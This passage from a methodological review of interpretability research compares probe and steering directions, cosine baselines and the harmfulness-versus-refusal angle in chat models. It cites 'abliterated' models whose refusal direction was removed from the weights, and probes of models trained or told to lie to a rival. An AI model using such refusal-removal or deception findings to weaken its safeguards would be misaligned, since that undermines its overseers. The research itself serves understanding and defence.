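Another test is whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The direction that steers format detects it with an AUC of about 1, but for fabrication the refusal vector's AUC is only about 0.7. This test seems more informative than measuring the angle between directions, because it uses real activations. But the results cover only two behaviours in one model, and format may be a special case. The choice of format depends on a single token, and the steering vector raises that token's score almost directly, a few layers before the output.

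### Is the cosine the same across models?

Galeone and colleagues still claim that the cosine is a stable signature of the gap between detection and control. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in Gemma 2-2B-it, Gemma 2-9B-it, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with a chance level of 0.02. They argue that an artefact of token choice would not recur across models with unrelated vocabularies.

However, they used the same token sets in every model, and the sets for the two vectors both include "I", "The" and "It". A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much the overlap matters.

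Suppose that all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then only the shared tokens contribute to the dot product between the token detector and the refusal vector. Before scaling, each token has a weight of 1/5 in the detector and 1/4 in the refusal vector, with a plus sign if the vector promotes it and a minus sign if it suppresses it:

| Shared token | Weight in token detector | Weight in refusal vector | Product |
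|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | +1/5 | +1/4 | +1/20 |
| "The" | −1/5 | −1/4 | +1/20 |
| "It" | +1/5 | −1/4 | −1/20 |

The products add up to 1/20, or 0.05. The detector has ten tokens, so its length is $\sqrt{10 \times 1/25} \approx 0.632$. The refusal vector has eight, so its length is $\sqrt{8 \times 1/16} \approx 0.707$. The cosine is therefore

$$\frac{0.05}{0.632 \times 0.707} \approx 0.11$$

The overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 in any model, whatever the model had learned about uncertainty or refusal. The measured cosines for the two Gemma models are barely higher, at 0.12 and 0.13, while Llama's is further above it, at 0.20.

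Real token vectors differ in length, and related words tend to have similar vectors, so one can't just subtract 0.11 from each measurement. (A component common to all token vectors would make no difference, because it cancels in both contrasts.) A better check would be to drop the three shared tokens and recompute the cosines. Still, 0.11 is a much better baseline than 0.02, and it undermines the argument from agreement across models, because an artefact of overlapping tokens would recur in every model that uses the same tokens.

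The same applies to the claim that the gap originates in pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. The cosine was 0.1197 in the base version of Gemma 2-2B and 0.1200 in the chat version. Both vectors come from the output weights, so later training hardly changed the relation between those weights. It did change how activations project onto the token detector. Real names scored higher than invented ones in the base model but lower in the chat model. Because the cosine stayed almost the same despite this reversal, it is weak evidence about detection.

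The calculation doesn't change the negative finding. The vectors are far from aligned, and removing the overlap would probably bring the cosine closer to zero. The activation detector's value of −0.06 doesn't depend on shared tokens in this way, and neither do the steering results.

Behaviour also varies widely between models with similar cosines. Gemma 2-2B-it usually fabricates answers to questions about invented things, Qwen refuses about 40% of those questions, and Llama refuses all of them. Llama does answer questions about real things, so its refusals must depend on information about which names are invented. Galeone and colleagues take Llama as evidence that refusal does not depend on detection, but they accept that this information may travel along a different detection direction, which is quite likely if detection is a class of directions.

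### Why a readable property may not control behaviour

Other studies have found properties that are easy to detect but hard to steer, and the reasons seem to differ between cases.

Sometimes the behaviour may not depend on the property. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which people take more risks after a loss still on paper than after one they have settled. They computed a difference-in-means direction between settled and paper outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The direction correctly ranked 91% of new pairs of prompts, and 81% of the pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

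They then steered with it on 648 prompts. The median change was zero for wagers on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and for risk ratings. Average wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "paper".

But the model's wagers may never have depended on this distinction, in which case even a vector that perfectly controlled the model's representation of settled and paper outcomes would not have changed them. Within matched pairs, the difference in the reading barely correlated with the difference in the wager (0.07). Walsh and Barkett therefore also asked the model to classify each outcome. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering away lowered it to 12%, which is weak evidence that the vector has any effect.

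The pushes may also have been too small. Their lengths ranged from 50 to 150, while the average natural gap along the direction was 137 on the prompts used for steering and 417 on those used to extract the direction. Walsh and Barkett argue that even weak pushes in opposite directions should have opposite effects, but their only push towards "paper" had a length of 50, about a third of the smaller gap. They limit their conclusion to this model, layer and method.

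A probe may also detect something that the network has carried over from the prompt. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.990 after only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the larger models' own answers were close to chance. A property that a probe can detect this well in a barely trained network may closely follow the wording of the prompt.

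Xun then pushed activations along each probe's weights and compared the effect with random pushes of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within the range for random pushes. The push made the right answer less likely in four combinations from early in training and more likely in one other. About two of 48 would fall outside the range by chance, so the four decreases are only suggestive. Xun reports that stronger pushes did not help. Trained probe weights are a weak choice for steering, for the covariance reasons given in the previous section, so these results don't show that other vectors would have failed.

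Information may also be present in a place that later layers don't read it from. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count objects. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own activations, and has an additional summary token. They copied activations from an image with two objects into the processing of an image with one, rather than steering, and checked whether the answer changed to two.

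In the last layers of a small image model, a probe could read the count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count much less accurately from the same patches, yet copying their activations did change the answer. The probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the last layers. Presumably the patches have passed on their information by the end, so changing them is too late. This is only one image model, but the same timing problem could affect steering in a language model, where the best layer for a probe may come after the decision.

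The best detector of a property can also steer it less effectively than a flawed detector at the same layer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the correct answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation has to detect the true bit. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to rivals, the ally-only probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model spoke to a rival, which is almost perfectly backwards. The probe trained on both had an AUC of 1.000.

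Jayabahu then steered a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied because of an instruction. When the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals varied from 16% to 93% under steering with the ally-only direction at layer 32, depending on the strength and sign of the added vector. With the more accurate truth direction, it varied only from 37% to 52%. In the model trained to lie, steering with the accurate direction changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

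A natural explanation is that the ally-only direction partly represents the answer the model is about to give, which is closer to the output than the truth is. Jayabahu doesn't claim this, because adding the same push in every conversation could favour one answer over the other. The angle between the two directions again predicted their effects poorly. The effects were similar at layers where the directions were nearly identical and different at layer 32, where their cosine was 0.60, but neither direction had much effect at layer 40, where the cosine was lowest.

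### A truth detector that does affect answers

A direction that detects a property well can also be one that the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They reproduced an existing truth probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. When they removed the probe's direction from the activations at layer 20, the model changed its answer on 18.1% of statements.

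Removing 16 random sparse-autoencoder features changed only 0.7% of answers. This comparison is lenient because only a few features are active at once, so most random choices remove almost nothing. Even so, 18.1% is a substantial effect, and the answers remained well formed.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested which components of the direction were responsible. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed only 6.8% of answers. Removing another 16, which ranked highly both for alignment with the probe and for estimated influence on the answer, changed 12.1%, although it altered the activations less than half as much. A direction can therefore affect behaviour even though the components that the probe weights most heavily contribute little to that effect.

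Removing the more influential features of a truth detector changed the model's answers without making it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal mostly made the model more likely to call statements false.

### What a failed steering attempt can prove

When steering fails, the experiment may be flawed. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B in puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe predicted with 97% accuracy which one it was about to name, but predicted the final answer with only 22% accuracy, close to the 19% expected by chance.

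The researchers tested whether these signals control what the model writes. Before looking at the results, they decided that the steering experiment would count only if steering at the point where the model states its answer changed that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the signals control the model's writing.

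An exploratory follow-up shows why this was sensible. Instead of adding a vector, Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The activation at that layer clearly affected the next name, but someone who had trusted the steering method, which had failed its check, could have concluded that the layer did not matter. Han and colleagues point out that the replacement's success is unsurprising, because the whole activation must contain whatever the model needs to write the next word.

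A failed attempt to steer is much more informative if another vector, added at the same place and with similar strength, does change the behaviour. Jayabahu's study includes this comparison, and the ally-only direction steered well where the accurate one did not. The study by Galeone and colleagues does too, and the token detector reduced fabrication while the activation detector increased it. Walsh and Barkett's classification test is only a weak version of this comparison. The random pushes in Xun's study show how large an effect could arise by chance, but not that the method could have steered the model with the right direction.

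Even with a good comparison, the result shows only that one vector, at one layer and token position, failed to steer one behaviour over a limited range of strengths. It doesn't show that the model ignores the property, because another vector that detects the same property might steer the behaviour well.

Directional ablation has a related weakness, because it can leave the targeted information in the activations. When Jayabahu removed the accurate truth direction, the model's answers stayed the same, but a new probe trained on the altered activations still recovered the true bit with an AUC of 1.000. The bit remained partly readable even after Jayabahu removed eight directions at once. Later layers could therefore still have used it, so the unchanged answers are not evidence that they didn't.

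## How is the angle between two extracted vectors measured?

The 83-degree angle in the study of invented names was hard to interpret, and so are other published angles. The angle between two vectors depends on how researchers extracted them, and interpreting it requires knowing what angles unrelated vectors would have.

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine of the angle is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

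The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Angles in the middle of the range can mislead, because a cosine of 0.30 corresponds to 73 degrees, which sounds close to a right angle. The squared cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 9% in this example. Swapping the two classes in a difference in means reverses the vector and the sign of the cosine, so researchers often report the absolute value.

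### How the extraction affects the angle

A difference in means picks up anything that differs on average between two sets of prompts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Punctuation alone could separate the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed it. Two directions extracted from prompts with this flaw could both contain a full-stop component, which would raise their cosine even if nothing else connected them.

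Reusing a set of prompts can have a similar effect. Suppose one direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, and another is the refused average minus the same harmless average. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5) simply because both start from the harmless average.

The choice of tokens can also change the angle a great deal. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of turning a prompt's activations into a single vector, in four chat models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One way is to take the activation at the last token of the chat prompt. The other, max-pooling, takes the largest value that each entry reaches at any token of the request. At the same layer, the resulting harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average. Yet each still separated harmful from harmless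 prompts when applied to the other kind of vector, with AUCs of about 0.91 to 0.99. (Llorente-Saguer also fitted the two directions by different methods, but in a related comparison the methods gave directions only 9 degrees apart.)

The 73-degree angle might mean that the two vectors represent different concepts, since the refusal signal seems to build up at the end of a chat prompt. The vectors might also be two views of one concept, and Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that these measurements do not show which interpretation is correct.

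The layer mattered less in this study. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer where a direction best separated the prompts in a validation set. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this was layer 20 with max-pooling and layer 12 with the last token. The angle was 78 degrees at layer 20 and 85 degrees at layer 12. Choosing the vector that best controls refusal, as Arditi and colleagues did, could give yet another layer.

An angle that sounds large may also have little practical effect. Llorente-Saguer compared the harm directions of chat models with those of "abliterated" versions, in which other developers had removed the refusal direction from the weights. The directions were 11 to 42 degrees apart, but using the chat model's direction on the abliterated version lowered AUC by at most 0.003.

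### The cosine expected by chance

Researchers judge whether a cosine is large by comparing it with a null, the range of cosines between unrelated vectors. The simplest null uses random vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction.

Take a fixed unit vector $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, which changes no angles. The cosine is then just $v_1$, the first entry of $v$. The squares of the entries of $v$ add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/d$:

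$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \mathbb{E}[v_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The cosine averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

| Dimensions | Typical size of a chance cosine | 95th percentile of its absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Activations have 4,096 entries in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A cosine of 0.10 between two vectors of that length is far above chance, but it would be unremarkable between vectors with 15 entries.

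### How many dimensions do activations use?

Activations with 4,096 entries may vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. The participation ratio estimates the effective number of dimensions in use. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal axis, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the activations vary equally along $k$ axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is $k$. With variances of 4 and 0.25, as in the earlier example of Fisher's discriminant, the ratio is $4.25^2/(4^2 + 0.25^2)$, or 1.12, so the two dimensions behave almost like one.

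A short calculation shows why this number is useful for judging angles. Suppose we draw $u$ and $v$ independently, with mean zero and the same covariance as the activations. The average of $(u^{\top}v)^2$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the average squared length of each vector is $\sum_i \lambda_i$. The typical squared cosine is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{PR}$$

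So the typical chance cosine is about $1/\sqrt{PR}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Researchers call a null built from such vectors covariance-matched.

The difference is large at the end of a chat prompt. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the participation ratio at the control token where a chat model commits to a reply. The ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B after rescaling the activations (9.4 without rescaling). At the last token of the text itself, it was between 42 and 97 in the three models measured there.

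A ratio estimated from $n$ prompts cannot exceed $n - 1$, so a small sample can make any position look narrow. Reblitz-Richardson used 240 texts, or 128 for GPT-OSS, and checked the result by shuffling the values of each entry across texts, which preserves each entry's variance but removes the correlations between entries. The real ratios were 4 to 8% of the shuffled ones, so the narrowness comes from correlations, not the sample size.

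### Refusal and moral judgment at the same token

Reblitz-Richardson extracted two directions at this token. The refusal direction is the difference in mean activation between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The judgment direction is the difference between activations that precede moral approval and those that precede disapproval.

| Model | Participation ratio | Refusal–judgment cosine | 95th percentile of the null |
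|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three cosines are well above 0.016, the typical value for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but below the 95th percentile of the covariance-matched null, so they are not clear evidence that refusal and judgment are related. Qwen's result is the weakest of the three. Reblitz-Richardson warns that rescaling the activations shifts both Qwen's cosine and its null.

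The low cosines in OLMo and Llama don't support Reblitz-Richardson's further claim of active separation. If the activations varied equally in 15 dimensions, about 29% of random pairs would have an absolute cosine of 0.10 or less, and only a value below about 0.02 would be unusually small at the 5% level. The test was also unlikely to find a moderate relation, because Reblitz-Richardson required a cosine at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile, which in OLMo meant 0.46 or more.

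Another comparison in the same paper suggests that even the choice of covariance-matched null matters. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in OLMo's base model, before chat training, and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine was 0.155, compared with an average of 0.012 for random directions in the full space and a 95th percentile of 0.070 for a single-direction covariance-matched null. So the base model appears to contain a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

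The thresholds of 0.070 and 0.41 both apply to refusal directions at the same token and layer of OLMo models. They may differ because activations vary very little along the refusal direction. Random vectors with the activations' covariance mostly point along high-variance axes, so they would have small cosines with the refusal direction and larger ones with each other. A null that keeps the refusal direction fixed and randomises only the other vector would therefore give a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.070, the refusal–judgment cosine of 0.10 would count as a weak relation.

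### Estimation noise makes vectors look perpendicular

Researchers estimate a direction from a limited number of prompts, so the estimate includes random error. In a space with many effective dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to the direction being compared with the estimate. The error lengthens the estimated vector but adds almost nothing to the dot product, which moves the cosine towards 0 and the angle towards 90 degrees.

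Suppose the estimates are $\hat u = u + e$ and $\hat v = v + f$, where $e$ and $f$ are independent errors that average zero. The reliability of $\hat u$ is the share of its expected squared length that comes from the true vector:

$$r_u = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The measured cosine is then approximately the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{r_u r_v}$, so dividing by this factor corrects it:

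$$\cos(u, v) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat u, \hat v)}{\sqrt{r_u r_v}}$$

Researchers can estimate the reliability by splitting the prompts into random halves, extracting a direction from each half and taking the cosine $c$ between the two. This gives the reliability of a direction based on half the prompts. Using all the prompts halves the average squared error, so the reliability of the full direction is $2c/(1+c)$, the Spearman–Brown formula.

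Reblitz-Richardson did this with 200 random splits of 400 prompts per class, and found reliabilities of 0.99 for both the base model's direction and the chat model's refusal direction. The correction raised the cosine between them only from 0.155 to 0.156, so noise does not explain the low value.

The correction can change the conclusion when the directions are less reliable. If two directions each had a reliability of 0.5, a measured cosine of 0.30 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.30/0.5, or 0.60. The angle would fall from 73 degrees to 53 degrees.

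Reliability can easily be near 0.5 when the difference in means is small compared with the total spread of the activations. Suppose the true difference has length 1, and each of 4,096 entries has a within-class variance of 0.01. With 100 prompts per class, the expected squared error is 4,096 × 0.01 × (1/100 + 1/100), or 0.82, so the reliability is 1/1.82, or about 0.55. With 400 prompts per class, it is about 0.83.

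The correction assumes the two errors are independent. If both directions use the same harmless prompts, they share part of their error, which can raise the cosine instead of lowering it. Splitting the data also can't reveal a systematic flaw. For example, a component that tracks full stops would appear in both halves and make the direction look more reliable.

### The angle depends on the scale

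Even without noise, the angle depends on the units of each entry. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first entry of each by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. If we divide the first entry of each by 3, the cosine is −0.8 and the angle is 143 degrees.

Real activations can have entries on very different scales. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that, at tokens within the text, the largest entry held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo. Random vectors with Qwen's or Llama's covariance nearly all point along the large entry, so the 95th percentile of the null was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo. A null this high cannot be used to identify related directions.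 The large entry also produced a cosine of 0.90 between two moral directions in Qwen that were constructed differently.

The usual remedy is to standardise the activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Another remedy is to remove the dominant dimensions, but the two remedies can give opposite results. One test measured how much of the refusal direction lay within a set of moral directions. Refusal scored higher than the control directions after standardising (0.20 against 0.10), but lower after the dominant dimensions were removed (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the token position or prompt format instead of choosing between the remedies.

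Whitening standardises activations and also removes correlations, so that they vary equally in every direction. In the earlier example, the difference in means, (2, 1), was 56 degrees from the best detector, Fisher's discriminant, (0.5, 4). The standard deviations were 2 and 0.5, and dividing the difference in means by them gives (1, 2). Detector weights scale the opposite way, so we multiply them by 2 and 0.5, which also gives (1, 2). The two vectors now point in the same direction, although the activations contain the same information and the detector's scores are unchanged.

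### A scale based on meaning

One might hope that training picks out the correct scale. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that it does not, at least at the model's output. There, the probability of a word depends on the dot product between a vector for the context, $\lambda$, and a vector for the word, $\gamma$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ and get the same dot products:

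$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^{\top}(A\gamma) = \lambda^{\top}\gamma$$

Two versions of a model that differ only by $A$ make identical predictions, but the angles between their word directions are generally different. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that formulations of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the two versions of the model count as the same, an ordinary angle is not a property of the representation.

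Park and colleagues propose choosing the scale by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French and male or female. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes all such pairs perpendicular. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two concept directions $a$ and $b$ with

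$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^{\top} M b$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. They also assume that the readings for two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word chosen at random from the vocabulary. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension. They set them all to 1, without claiming a principled reason, and get $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. Using this $M$ amounts to whitening those vectors.

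This scale is useful because it makes a concept's measurement and intervention directions coincide. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it to put context and word vectors into a shared space. Park and colleagues tested the scale on 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and found that most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding the resulting male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a similar test, the vector left the choice between "king" and "King" unchanged.

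The intervention results are better evidence than the right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, found near-right angles in the same whitened space between joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites. It also found them between nonsense categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly", and when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. Whitening makes such chance right angles more likely because it spreads the vectors over all available dimensions.

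It is also unclear how to apply this scale to harm and refusal. Park and colleagues define it for concepts that single output words can express, and they do not cover the intermediate layers where researchers extract most harm and refusal directions. Harm and refusal are also arguably separable concepts, because a model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A causal inner product would then make their directions perpendicular by definition, so the angle could not be evidence that they are separate.

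### What to report with an angle

No single scale or null suits every purpose, so a report of an angle should give enough detail for readers to judge the choices. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of refusal directions before and after chat training comes close to a complete report:

| Detail | Refusal before and after chat training |
|---|---|
| Models and layer | OLMo-3-7B base and instruct, layer 16 |
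| Prompts | 400 per class |
| Token and pooling | The control token just before the reply, no pooling |
| Extraction method | Difference in means |
| Cosine | 0.155, with a 95% interval of 0.147 to 0.162 |
| Reliability | 0.99 for both directions |
| Null | Average of 0.012 for random directions; covariance-matched 95th percentile of 0.070 |

Researchers should also report whether they standardised or whitened the activations, and ideally give the cosine with and without that step. They should describe any prompts used to extract both directions. For a covariance-matched null, they should give the participation ratio and say whether both vectors were random or only one.

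A claim that two directions are separate also needs a positive control, the same measurement on directions that ought to be related. In Reblitz-Richardson's work, the share of each moral direction's length that lay within the space spanned by other moral directions was only 0.40 to 0.47 at OLMo's decision token, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions. Even moral directions did not look related to each other at that token, so a low value for refusal could not show that refusal was unrelated to morality.

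## How far apart are the harmfulness and refusal directions?

Most published measurements put the harmfulness and refusal directions 60 to 85 degrees apart, but one puts them 12 degrees apart. These angles are hard to compare because researchers use the same two names for vectors built from different prompts and tokens. In some studies, both vectors come from the same prompts.

### The published angles

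Zhao and colleagues measured the angle in Llama 2, Llorente-Saguer in four chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and Reblitz-Richardson in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3-7B. The Gemma-2-9B figure comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In the table, "decision token" means the control token just before the model's reply.

| Model | "Harmfulness" vector | "Refusal" vector | Layer | Cosine | Angle | Null |
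|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | Refused harmful minus answered harmless, last instruction token | Same prompts, last prompt token | Average | About 0.1 | 84° | None |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench minus Alpaca, max-pooled | Same prompts, last prompt token | 20 / 12 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 78° / 85° | None |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | As above | As above | 18 | 0.31 | 72° | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | As above | As above | 7 / 11 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 77° / 79° | None |
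| Gemma-3-1B | As above | As above | 15 | 0.45 | 63° | None |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful minus harmless, last instruction token | Refused minus answered, later token | – | 0.16 | 81° | None |
| GPT-OSS-20B | As above | Overlapping prompts, same token | – | 0.977 | 12° | None |
| GPT-OSS-20B | As above | Refusal direction in the reasoning trace | – | 0.49 | 61° | None |
| OLMo-3-7B | Harmful minus harmless in the base model, decision token | Refused minus answered in the chat model, decision token | 16 | 0.155 | 81° | 0.070 (95th percentile) |
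| Gemma-2-9B | Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 20 | 0.10 | 84° | None |

The angle between the two directions averages 73 degrees across Llorente-Saguer's four models, with a standard deviation of 7. A preprint from March 2026 reports that the directions are strongly opposed in early layers but at a chance-level angle in late ones.

It is hard to tell whether a cosine of 0.1 or 0.2 means that two directions are weakly related or unrelated without knowing what cosine unrelated directions would have. Zhao and colleagues call their 0.1 low because the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.57 with requests that Llama 2 refused and −0.14 with requests that it accepted. But those cosines compare a direction with the activations of individual requests, so they show how strongly the direction responds to refusals and don't provide a baseline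 for comparing two directions. Compared with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 would indicate a weak relation. If activations vary in only 10 to 15 effective dimensions, as they do at the decision token in other models, 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness and refusal directions can look nearly identical, moderately related or nearly perpendicular, depending on where the refusal vector comes from. The harmfulness direction has a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction from later in the prompt, but 0.977 with a refusal direction from the same instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson built the two vectors behind the 0.977 figure from overlapping contrasts and warns that their agreement is close to a tautology. In the reasoning that the model writes before answering, the cosine is 0.57 with raw activations and 0.49 with standardised ones.

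A base model has not yet been trained to refuse as chat models are, so its harmful-minus-harmless vector should contain less refusal than a chat model's. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between this vector and the later chat model's refusal direction at 13 OLMo checkpoints late in pretraining. Over this period, the vector settled into its final direction (its cosine with the final version rose from 0.93 to 1.0) without turning towards the refusal direction (that cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155).

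But some of the 81 degrees may be unrelated to refusal, because chat training can rotate other directions too. In the same OLMo model, it rotated a set of moral directions by about 40 degrees. In Gemma-3-1B, Llorente-Saguer found that the harm directions of the base and chat models were 73 degrees apart, although both came from the same prompts and extraction method. That angle is as large as the average angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

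### Harmful or harmless, refused or answered

Sorting requests by whether they are harmful and whether the model refuses them gives four groups:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A plain request for help with a crime | A harmful request that gets past the model |
| Harmless | "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" | A request for a cake recipe |

The question about strangling options is from XSTest, a dataset that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. A strangle is an investment strategy, but Llama 3 refused to explain it.

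Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $a$ to the average activation at some token, and that an upcoming refusal adds a vector $b$:

$$\mu = \mu_0 + a\,[\text{harmful}] + b\,[\text{refused}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The standard refusal direction is the average for refused harmful requests minus the average for answered harmless ones, which equals $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ were perpendicular and equally long, this vector would be 45 degrees from each. Isolating refusal would require comparing refused and answered requests that are equally harmful, while isolating harmfulness would require comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model treats the same way.

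Zhao and colleagues' two directions both have the form $a + b$, because both mainly compare refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, but they are taken at different tokens. If harmfulness dominates at the last token of the instruction and refusal dominates at the last token of the prompt, the angle between the vectors is roughly the angle between harmfulness and refusal. But a model could also represent the same mixture along different vectors at different tokens, and then the angle would be large even though the vectors didn't separate harmfulness from refusal.

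Their better evidence comes from the two groups where harmfulness and refusal disagree. For each request, they measured whether its activation was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Activations at the last token of the instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the average for harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the average for harmless requests it answered. At the last token of the prompt, activations instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them. This held for Llama 3 and Qwen2 from early layers on, but for Llama 2 only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens around and between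 these two, and found that both groups were sorted by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token.

The groups come from different datasets, which weakens this evidence somewhat. The refused harmless requests are from XSTest, and many of the answered harmful ones are from Sorry-Bench, which includes categories of harm that models often fail to refuse. The reference averages use mostly AdvBench, JailbreakBench (another set of harmful requests) and Alpaca. Differences between datasets could affect which average a request is closer to, but they would not easily explain why the pattern reverses between two tokens of the same prompts.

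Llorente-Saguer's 73-degree angle has the same problem as the Llama 2 angle. The two vectors that form it both compare AdvBench prompts with Alpaca prompts, without sorting them by whether the model refused. There is also no check comparable to the one for the Llama 2 angle.

### Refusals of harmless requests

*There Is More to Refusal* compares all four groups directly. The researchers built directions for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, using the template token just before the reply. They built a direction from each of many small samples of a large prompt pool, then compared these with four reference directions, two from the same pool and two from XSTest.

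The table gives average cosines. Each column is a contrast computed from the small samples.

| Reference direction | Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless, large pool | 0.92 | 0.10 | – |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful, large pool | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
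| Refused harmful minus answered harmless, XSTest | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful, XSTest | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

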